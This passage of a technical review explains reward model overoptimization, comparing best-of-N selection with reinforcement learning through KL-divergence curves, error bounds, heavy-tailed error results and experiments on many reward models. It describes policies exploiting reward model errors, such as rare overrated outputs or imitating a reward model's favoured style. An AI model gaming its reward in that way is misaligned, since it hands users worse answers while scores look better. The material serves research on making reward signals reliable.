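One question from their experiment shows how the selected answer changes as N increases. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30 was a muddled sentence about stirring liquid, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.15. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, the winner was an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions don't follow the smooth average curve, and here the gold score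 recovered to 0.55 at N = 30,000, where the winner was an answer about potholes.

That last score also shows a limit of the design, because the gold model rated potholes above the correct answer. The experiment measures how a small reward model differs from a larger one, but not how the larger one differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues describe that second difference as a separate source of overoptimization that their setup leaves out.

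### Where the curves peak

For best-of-N, the slope of the true reward is a − 2b·d. It reaches zero at

d = a/(2b)

where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, which reaches zero at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

where the gain is b·d. The constants come from separate fits, so a developer can't take a and b from one method and use them to predict the other's peak.

The formulas also give the point where overoptimization cancels the whole gain. For best-of-N, this is d = a/b, twice the peak distance and four times the peak KL divergence. Because KL grows with the logarithm of N, reaching that point takes a very large N. In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true reward peaks at 4 nats, or N of about 150. The gain returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. If the formula holds that far, a developer who picks N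 too large will lose part of the benefit of selection but is unlikely to do worse, on average, than with no selection. Selection can still give a worse result on a single prompt, as it did with the tornado answer.

For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak gain. A training run can reach this point by continuing, because its KL divergence grows with every step.

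A faulty reward model therefore need not cause overoptimization. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*: overoptimization requires error in the proxy, but it begins only when the optimization is strong enough for the damage to outweigh the improvement. If N is small enough, best-of-N can stay on the rising part of its curve even with a rather poor reward model.

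### What later work confirmed and revised

The correction by Beirami and colleagues affects the horizontal axis of the best-of-N curves, which is KL divergence. Where the formula overstates the divergence, earlier plots placed best-of-N too far to the right, so its true reward at a given KL is at least as good as those plots showed.

The reinforcement learning curve also describes direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fit their results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The paper measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's output, so this too is agreement with a model's judgment.

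Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 publicly available reward models on 500 mathematics problems, which have right answers. They used each model to select among 1,024 solutions per problem (about 5.93 nats). They then fitted the best-of-N formula to the reward model's scores and to actual accuracy, and measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve. This measure tracked how well each reward model did in best-of-64 selection, and it also tracked the results of PPO training, with an r² above 0.7. Damage under selection is therefore informative about damage under training, at least in mathematics. Kim and colleagues did not test the formula against alternatives.

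Gao and colleagues had left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an answer. In their simplified mathematical model, outputs have independent, normally distributed true rewards, and the learner sees M comparisons. The achievable gain then grows as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. The √K part matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The log M part is a cap set by the data: once K passes roughly log M, more optimization can't find anything that the comparisons reveal.

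They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. N went up to 8,192, or about 8 nats of optimization. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score over all values of N. A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that score when the comparison labels were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the growth is slow, but its exact form is less certain. Either way, a developer needs many times more preference data to benefit from a much larger N.

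Their theory predicts a limit on the gain in true reward but not the later fall. It assumes the optimizer has an ideal proxy, the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and extra optimization against such a proxy is at worst useless. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models that fall short of that ideal.

Aouad and colleagues also replaced best-of-N with a method that reweights the same 8,192 samples according to the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, and found the same scaling. Reinforcement learning aims for that solution, but reweighting samples isn't training, and they leave policy training to future work. The newer evidence is therefore stronger on selection than on how selection compares with training.

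### Selecting at every step

Best-of-N makes one choice per output, whereas a search can make one at each stage by sampling several short continuations, keeping the one that scores highest, and continuing from there. This requires scoring unfinished text, which is harder. The chain rule for KL divergence gives how far the search moves the output distribution. The divergence between two distributions over whole outputs equals the sum, over the steps, of the average divergence between their next-step distributions.

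Suppose an output has 20 steps and the search keeps the best of 4 continuations at each. Every step contributes log 4 − 3/4 = 0.636 nats, so the total is

20 × 0.636 ≈ 12.7 nats

Best-of-N would need an N of about 900,000 to reach 12.7 nats. The search reaches that by sampling 80 short continuations, which is the same amount of text as 4 complete outputs. Best-of-4 on complete outputs generates as much text but moves the distribution by 0.64 nats.

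| Procedure | Text generated, in complete outputs | KL divergence (nats) | Most that it can multiply an output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 complete outputs | 4 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Best of 4 continuations at each of 20 steps | 4 | 12.7 | 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion |
| Best of 900,000 complete outputs | 900,000 | 12.7 | 900,000 |

These KL figures are upper bounds, and the bound is looser for a search because short continuations repeat more often than whole answers. If each step had only two equally likely continuations, the total would be 9.2 nats, still more than best-of-N reaches with 10,000 samples. Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to this kind of blockwise selection and report that it generally achieves a tradeoff between reward and KL similar to that of best-of-N, with N a tenth as large.

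A developer can't use the best-of-N curve to predict how 12.7 nats of stepwise selection will affect the true reward. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to selection on finished outputs and to PPO, and they listed beam search, a related stepwise method, among the forms of optimization still to explore. Even so, N = 4 doesn't guarantee that the optimization is mild if the system makes that selection 20 times in a row.

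### What KL divergence leaves out

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without raising either the proxy or the gold score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior substantially while adding little KL.

The derivation of the best-of-N formula shows why selection raises scores with so little KL divergence. If no samples tie, best-of-N changes an output's probability by a factor that depends only on where its score ranks, so all of the divergence comes from the change in the distribution of scores. Training changes weights that all outputs share, so an update that raises the scores may also change wording, format or tone in ways that don't affect them, and those changes count toward the KL divergence too. This extra divergence comes from how real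 networks learn. The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective would avoid it, because there, too, the change in an output's probability depends only on its score.

Optimization can also be measured by the proxy score, since both methods try to raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike than they did when plotted against KL. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-N, but it then peaked at a higher gold score. This counts against selection being inherently the more damaging way to use a reward model. It also means that reinforcement learning's much larger KL doesn't cause proportionally more damage.

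In training, the score affects outputs only through what the policy learns from it, whereas best-of-N uses the score directly to pick the output. With 64 samples, the returned output is on average at about the 98.5th percentile of the reward model's ranking for every prompt, near the top, where scoring errors tend to gather. Best-of-64 moves outputs less than training does, but the score determines more completely which output the user receives, and KL figures measure only the first difference.

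## Why selection finds the reward model's errors

A reward model can score nearly every output accurately and still choose badly, because an output can get the highest score either because it is good or because the model overrates it. A low average error gives limited assurance, since it describes the outputs a policy usually writes, while best-of-N returns unusual ones.

### A flaw in one output in a thousand

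Suppose a policy makes some mistake, such as citing a source that doesn't exist, in 1 output in 1,000, and the reward model scores any output with that mistake above every output without it. Best-of-N then returns an output with the mistake whenever at least one of the N samples contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

Suppose flawed outputs have a quality of 0, the quality of all other outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores those other outputs exactly right. The best of N evenly spread values averages N/(N + 1), so the average quality of the returned output is 0.999^N · N/(N + 1).

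| N | Prompts that get a flawed output | Average true quality of the returned output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Average quality peaks at an N of about 31, falls back to the level of a single sample at about 690, and then declines toward zero. Even near the peak, where average quality is higher than with a single sample, more users get a flawed answer. Over a million prompts, about 16,000 users would get one with best-of-16, compared with about 1,000 with single samples.

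This reward model would look excellent in testing. Its mean squared error is 0.001, and it ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. A developer who checked it on 500 random pairs would have a 37% chance of missing the flaw.

Training can amplify the same flaw by reinforcing it each time the policy samples it. The amount of amplification depends on how much higher the reward model scores flawed outputs than others. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, if all other outputs scored the same and flawed ones scored 7β higher, flawed outputs would rise from 0.1% to 52% of the total. Best-of-N returns a flawed output from its samples even if it scores only slightly higher than the rest, but it can make the flaw at most N times as common.

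### How fast the error can grow

That limit of N applies to every output, and it leads to a general bound. Let Δ be the gap between an output's score and its true reward, ignoring the sign, and let e be the root-mean-square of Δ over the reference policy's outputs. Then

(E_BoN[Δ])² ≤ E_BoN[Δ²] ≤ N · E_ref[Δ²] = N · e²

where E_BoN averages over the outputs that best-of-N returns and E_ref over ordinary samples. The left-hand inequality holds because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Taking square roots gives

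average error on selected outputs ≤ e√N

If e is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.1 at N = 4, 0.2 at N = 16 and 0.4 at N = 64. At N = 400 it reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out, because no error on that scale can be larger than 1.

The average error can be far below the bound. In the example with the rare flaw, e is about 0.032, so the bound at N = 100 is 0.32, while the average error is 0.095. The average error comes closest to the bound when the errors affect outputs that occur about once in N samples. Such outputs are rare enough to have little effect on e, but common enough to appear in most batches of N samples. With e = 0.05 and N = 16, a nearly worst case is a reward model that overrates 1 output in 16 by 0.2, enough to rank that output first, and scores the rest correctly. Best-of-16 then returns an overrated output 64% of the time, for an average error of 0.13.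 As a developer raises N, the most damaging flaws are rarer ones, which a test of fixed size is less likely to include.

Aminian and colleagues use a measure of error that moves from the average case to the worst case. Writing s for a sharpness setting, it is

tilted error = (1/s) · log E_ref[e^(s·Δ²)]

As s approaches 0, the tilted error becomes the mean squared error, and as s grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any output. The same s controls selection in a softened version of best-of-N, which draws one of the N samples at random with probability proportional to e^(s·score). This becomes ordinary best-of-N as s grows very large. For the rare flaw, the tilted error is about 0.001 when s is near 0, 0.31 at s = 10 and 0.93 at s = 100. The reward model is the same in all three cases, so a developer can't state its accuracy without specifying how sharply the system will select.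 Aminian and colleagues compute Δ from where an output ranks among the policy's samples, not from its raw score, so a distortion that preserves the ranking doesn't count as error.

### Good outputs have to be there too

A developer can keep the error small by keeping N small, but then the samples may not include a good output. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this tradeoff. It defines a selection method's regret as the gap in average true reward between the method and a target policy that does well by the true reward. The method can sample from the reference policy, see the probability of each sample and query the reward model, but it can't observe the true reward.

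The regret depends on coverage, which describes how well the reference policy's samples represent the outputs that the target policy relies on:

C = E_target[π_target(y) / π_ref(y)]

C is 1 if the two policies are identical, and large if the target often writes outputs that the reference policy rarely writes. For example, if the reference policy solves a problem one time in ten, a target that writes only those correct solutions makes each of them ten times as likely, so C is 10.

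Huang and colleagues prove that, once C is at least 16, every selection method has some worst case in which its regret is at least

¼ · e√C

With e = 0.05 and C = 100, this is 0.125. If good outputs are rare, the reward model can be badly wrong about them while e stays small. No method can then recover the missing information from the scores.

For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1, they show that regret is at most of the order of

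C/N + e√N

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The C/N part is the cost of failing to find a good output, and it falls as N grows. The e√N part is the cost of trusting the scores, and it rises. The best compromise is an N of the order of (C/e)^(2/3), which gives a regret of the order of (C·e²)^(1/3). A developer who made e a thousand times smaller would therefore improve this guarantee only a hundredfold, although the limit that applies to every method would fall a thousandfold.

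The gap is not just a product of loose mathematics. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret grows with e√N, and show that for every N there is a case in which best-of-N falls short of the best achievable rate. They attribute this to N controlling both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the score. They also point out that a developer may be unable to tell where the harmful range of N begins, especially for an individual prompt.

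Best-of-N does better when the target policy never raises any output's probability by more than a moderate factor. The regret from not finding a good output then shrinks exponentially with N, and a well-chosen N gives regret proportional to e, the same rate as the general limit. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition because the target raises the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. In the example with one correct solution in ten, 30 samples leave a 4% chance that none is correct. Best-of-N is therefore closer to ideal for picking a correct final answer than for picking the best of many essays, where the target may depend heavily on a few exceptional outputs.

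### Light tails, heavy tails

Average error also leaves out how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose an output's score is its true quality V plus an independent error X. Let V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let X follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Among outputs with a given score, the average true quality is the score divided by (1 + σ²). If m is the average of the largest of N standard normal values, best-of-N returns an output with

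average score = m√(1 + σ²)

average true quality = m / √(1 + σ²)

With σ = 1, the winner's true quality is 1.25 at N = 16, where m is 1.77, and 2.29 at N = 1,000, where m is 3.24. With σ = 3, these values fall to 0.56 and 1.02, and nine-tenths of the winning score is error. Normal errors make the reward model overrate the winner in every case and remove much of the benefit of selection, but the winner's true quality still improves with every increase in N.

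That result can reverse if the probability of large errors falls more slowly. When quality and error are both normal with standard deviation 1, an output is most likely to reach a score of 10 through a quality of 5 and an error of 5. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 samples, while a quality above 5 together with an error above 5 occurs about twice in a billion. Almost every output that scores above 10 therefore has ordinary quality and a huge error. The table shows what happens to the average quality of the selected outputs as selection gets stronger, if quality is normal.

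| Error distribution | Average true quality in the limit of strong selection |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises without limit, though slowly |
| Exceeds x with probability e^(−x) | Levels off 1 standard deviation above the policy's average |
| Exceeds x with probability 1/x³ | Falls back to the policy's average |

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of the rising and falling cases. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their theorems about selection cover keeping every output that scores above a threshold, which is close to best-of-N with a large N. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is heavy enough compared with quality's, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the policy's ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail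 shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

Heavy tails also undermine training. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence by very occasionally producing hugely overrated outputs. An output that scores 100,000 adds 10 to the average reward if the policy writes it once in 10,000 attempts. A developer can prevent this by squeezing the scores into a bounded range, but best-of-N will still pick the same output because the order of the scores doesn't change.

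To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores roughly followed a normal distribution, as did a smaller OpenAssistant reward model's scores on random strings of tokens. Starling's results on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for token strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found received 2.24, while Llama's own texts averaged 0.33. Llama would write that string with a probability of about e^(−1340), so best-of-N will effectively never sample it, though an attacker who can supply text directly may be able to use it.

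These results favor light tails, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and 16,000 samples provide little evidence about outputs rarer than 1 in 16,000. More importantly, light tails are reassuring only if the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are not. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, the true reward should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features that earn an undeserved score also tend to make an output worse, though they don't rule out that the reward models in those experiments had heavy tails.

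Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but selection still fails. Quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores outputs with a quality above 1 or below −1 exactly, and makes normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2 on the mediocre outputs between them. About one sample in 1,000 is a mediocre output that scores above 6, while only about one in a billion is an excellent output that scores that high. Strong selection therefore returns mediocre outputs. They say the average quality of the selected outputs approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. The limit appears to be 1, because mediocre outputs with a quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, but in either case strong selection doesn't get past the mediocre range.

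### Judged by wins instead of averages

These results all measure success by average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute that choice in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arguing that a numerical true reward may not exist when the only evidence is which of two answers people prefer. They also object to judging the reward model by squared error, because multiplying every score by 3 changes the squared error but not the output that best-of-N returns. Block also co-wrote the earlier analysis with Huang.

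Sriraman and Block measure the returned output by its win rate, the probability that it is truly better than a fresh sample from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error, the share of random pairs of outputs from that policy that it ranks wrongly, with an adjustment for ties. Pairwise error is closer to how developers fit reward models, since the Bradley-Terry loss also uses pairs.

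By these measures, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-N falls short of the target policy's win rate by at most

N · (pairwise error) + (the target's excess probability)

The excess is the part of the target policy's probability that exceeds N times the reference policy's, so it represents good outputs that N samples are unlikely to include. Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, no other method with the same access can do better by more than the logarithmic factor. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N is therefore about as good as selection can be.

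Both analyses can be right because rare outputs affect average reward and win rate differently. In the cases where Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N does poorly, a small set of outputs has a very high true reward. Missing those outputs greatly lowers the average reward but hardly affects the win rate, because a brilliant answer counts as one win, the same as an answer only slightly better than its competitor. The new analysis helps to explain why best-of-N does well in practice despite its simplicity, particularly where evaluators compare answers in pairs.

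It does not remove overoptimization, as Sriraman and Block say, and their bound on the shortfall still grows with N. In the example with the rare flaw, true quality is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the average quality in the table almost exactly equals the win rate, which rises to 94% and then falls to 37% at N = 1,000.

The win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. If selection slightly improves 98 answers in 100 and makes the other 2 dangerous, the win rate is 98%. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error gives no guarantee about average true reward. Their result therefore supports best-of-N well when the harm from a bad answer is about as large as the benefit from a good one, but much less when a single bad answer can do serious harm.

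### Selection in experiments

Cobbe and colleagues saw an early sign of the problem when they varied the number of solutions, N, that their verifier chose from. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, the share of grade-school mathematics problems solved rose until N reached about 400 and then declined. They suggested that, past that point, the search was finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They usually set N to 100, which gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

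Another of their comparisons hints at why the verifier was easy to fool. A large solution-generating model with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly. These results come from GPT-3 models in 2021, so the figure of 400 is not a guide to present-day systems.

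Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and a much larger N. They generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and drew repeated subsamples to simulate best-of-N. The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, at N = 8,192. GSM8K is Cobbe and colleagues' benchmark, MATH contains harder problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry. Each figure is the percentage increase in accuracy over the policy without selection.

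| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 3.3 ± 4.0 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 15.4 ± 4.3 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 41.7 ± 4.4 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 16.2 ± 6.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

On GSM8K with OASST, an OpenAssistant reward model, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, ending below that of the policy alone, while the score of the selected answers kept rising. The curves Gao and colleagues fitted suggest that too large an N will seldom do worse on average than no selection, but with a weak reward model it evidently can. The OpenAssistant model that looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues also had 1.4 billion parameters, which fits their view that light tails don't prevent a decline.

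The better reward models still gave large gains at N = 8,192, twenty times the N at which Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline. Accuracy may have peaked at a smaller N, though, because the table compares only the two ends of the curve. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between reward models, since LLAMA-RM had a higher average lift than the larger ARMO-RM on both MMLU and MATH. The evidence comes from small open models on questions with definite answers, where the theory is most favorable to best-of-N. The theory allows worse results on open-ended tasks, and Huang and colleagues leave tests in more realistic settings to future work.

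A low success rate can also mean that the samples contain nothing worth selecting. Huang and colleagues cite several studies, including Brown and colleagues (2024), as evidence that language models often produce good responses to standard tasks if sampled enough times. An experimenter can distinguish this problem from errors in the reward model by repeating the selection with the true answers instead of the reward model's scores.

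*VFScale* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a solution. The models solved mazes and computed an energy for each candidate solution, a number that is meant to be lower for better solutions. Without selection, a conventionally trained model solved 6% of 15 × 15 mazes. With N = 161, selection by energy raised the success rate to 11%, and selection by the true answers raised it to 17%. Poor scoring therefore lost about half of the possible gain, but even perfect scoring would have left most of the mazes unsolved.

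Zhang and colleagues improved the training so that energy tracked quality more closely, then compared energy with a separate verifier for choosing among the same samples. The verifier was a classifier that predicted what fraction of a maze solution was correct, and its predictions correlated at 0.99 with the true fractions.

| N | Solved, selecting by energy | Solved, selecting by the separate verifier |
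|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| 11 | 58.6% | 35.2% |
| 21 | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| 41 | 68.8% | 34.4% |
| 81 | 65.6% | 32.0% |

The verifier's success rate peaked at N = 21 and then drifted down, but it stayed above the rate without selection. Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by the verifier's inability to tell apart candidates that are all nearly right. The task makes this hard because a single wrong cell can break the path. Their representation of a 15 × 15 maze has 961 entries, so a solution with one mistake is still 99.9% correct.

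Their rank correlations support the explanation. At the end of refinement, the correlation between energy and true quality averaged 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings. For the verifier it averaged −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is hard to tell from no relationship.

A correlation of 0.99 can coexist with such poor ranking if it was measured on solutions that differ widely in quality. Suppose a score equals quality plus independent noise, and its correlation with quality is 0.99 across a broad test set. The standard deviation of the noise is then about 14% of that of quality. If the standard deviation of quality among the candidates for one maze is only a twentieth of that in the test set, the correlation among them is 0.33. Zhang and colleagues don't report how varied the solutions behind the 0.99 were, so this is only a possible explanation.

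The comparison tested only one classifier, on a task far from language, and the researchers who trained it were comparing it with their own method. It still shows that a developer can't infer from a high overall correlation that a verifier will choose well among the candidates for a single problem, but it doesn't establish that separate verifiers are generally worse.

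## Why a good training signal and a good selector are different things

Best-of-N needs a reward model only to put a good output first. Training also depends on how the reward model scores the other outputs and how far apart the scores are. A reward model can therefore be among the best available for selection but among the worst for training. Researchers who used the same reward models for both have found such cases, and have also found cases where training gives nearly the same result with reward models that select very differently.

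### Seventeen reward models in both uses

The broadest comparison comes from Malik and colleagues, who sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model with supervised fine-tuning but no training against a reward model. The prompts covered tasks including mathematics, coding and factual questions. For each of 113 reward models, they measured how good the top-scoring answers were, and these results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2. The close match makes sense because most of the benchmark also tests selection, by requiring a reward model to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones.

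They deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a policy with a lot to gain from selection.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The table lists them from the best selector to the worst. Tulu and Skywork are two collections of comparisons, and "flipped" marks reward models that the researchers deliberately made bad by reversing labels. The two result columns average different tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the PPO tasks.

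| Reward model built from | Comparisons used | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
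| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Both | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
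| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine of the reward models were built from a Tulu model and trained at least partly on Tulu comparisons with intact labels. Their benchmark scores range from about 50 to 69 and their best-of-16 results from 48.0 to 53.8, but the policies trained with them using PPO all score between 59.5 and 60.7. Across these nine models, selection and training results are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). The worst selector, at 48.0, produced a slightly better policy than average.

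### When training levels out the differences

Malik and colleagues report this plateau without establishing its cause. One likely reason is that the policy can gain only so much from such data. A version of Tulu 3 8B trained directly on the same preference data, without a separate reward model, scores 60.3, about the same as the nine PPO policies. The procedure also hid some weaknesses, because a KL penalty limited how far each policy moved and any decline after a run's best checkpoint didn't count.

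Training can also widen the differences between reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used six public reward models both to select outputs from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and to train it. The task was to answer questions to suit a particular user, and a larger language model judged how well each answer met that user's criteria. The original policy averaged 0.136. Best-of-16 selection raised the average with all six reward models, to between 0.179 and 0.226. Training with PPO gave averages from 0.077 to 0.333, a range more than five times as wide, and two of the trained policies scored below the original policy.

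Results varied more by subject than the averages show. Training with one reward model produced a policy that scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but only 0.043 on arts and 0.022 on society, down from the untrained policy's 0.123 and 0.138. Best-of-16 with the same reward model improved scores in all three areas.

The six reward models ranked in almost the same order in both uses, so a developer could have used the selection results to predict which ones would train well. However, the sizes of the differences between them depended on the use. Ma and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, which probably explains much of the contrast with Malik and colleagues, although neither group tested this. If a developer limits how far the policy moves, training may even out the differences between reasonably good reward models. Without a limit, a moderate weakness in the reward model can ruin the policy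 during training, whereas best-of-16 selection can't make any output more than 16 times as likely.

### Good selectors that trained badly

The three best selectors in the table were all built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. PPO with these reward models improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with about 6 points for the nine Tulu-based reward models. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same base model and differ in their later training. Malik and colleagues reran PPO with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

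Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Another of their experiments suggests how this might work. They had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models tended to rank answers from its own base model, or that model's relatives, higher than other reward models did. In best-of-16, all the candidates come from one policy, so a reward model's bias toward Llama's style, for example, raises their scores by similar amounts and rarely changes which one is selected. A policy in training can change its style, so it can score higher by imitating Llama without giving better answers. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it.

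The two reward models trained only on Skywork comparisons also did worse in PPO, despite fairly high benchmark scores. Their best-of-16 results of 50.0 and 49.2 were low too, below those of eight of the nine Tulu-based reward models. These results don't support Malik and colleagues' grouping of them with the Llama-based models as strong selectors that trained badly.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer can use the benchmark to pick an existing reward model for best-of-N. For PPO, they recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the developer's own policy.

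### Scores that rank well but lie close together

A reward model can also rank every output correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose a policy produces three outputs with equal probability, and the reward model correctly orders them with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Best-of-N picks the best output in any sample. But the advantages are only −0.01, 0 and 0.01, so a plain policy-gradient step barely changes the weights. The table compares these scores with a set that has the same order and wider gaps.

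| Scores | Best of the three | Advantages | Advantages divided by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | Third | −0.01, 0, 0.01 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Third | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyzed this effect using the reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt. They proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

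(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

leaving out factors that depend on the network, the length of the outputs and the KL penalty. The close scores in the table have a variance 2,500 times smaller than the wide ones, which makes this minimum time about 14 times longer. The gradient shrinks along with the variance. The proof also shows that it can't quickly grow back, because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink too.

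Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are. So the same reward model can be the best possible selector but an extremely slow training signal.

One test of the theory used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong reward model as the true reward. Five other reward models were trained on comparisons labeled by that true reward. They correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs, and their reward variance ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth was made by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order, which gave it 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. When the language model was trained with this sixth reward model, the true reward rose much more slowly than it did with less accurate ones.

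One of the inaccurate reward models gave better results than the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26, but only for the first couple of passes through the data. With the inaccurate reward models, the true reward stopped rising sooner and in some cases could fall. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence. The importance of variance therefore depends on how long the developer trains.

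High reward variance doesn't make up for low accuracy. In another experiment, with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. In the main experiment, after one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance alone and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Those figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the sixth, which the researchers designed to separate variance from accuracy.

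### What normalization changes

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the close scores and the wide ones get identical advantages (last column of the table of scores). This does more than putting each reward model on a common scale, which Razin and colleagues did for all of theirs. A reward model may use most of its range on outputs that the policy almost never writes and give nearly the same score to everything the policy does write. Normalizing within each group fixes that, but a single scale factor for the whole reward model doesn't.

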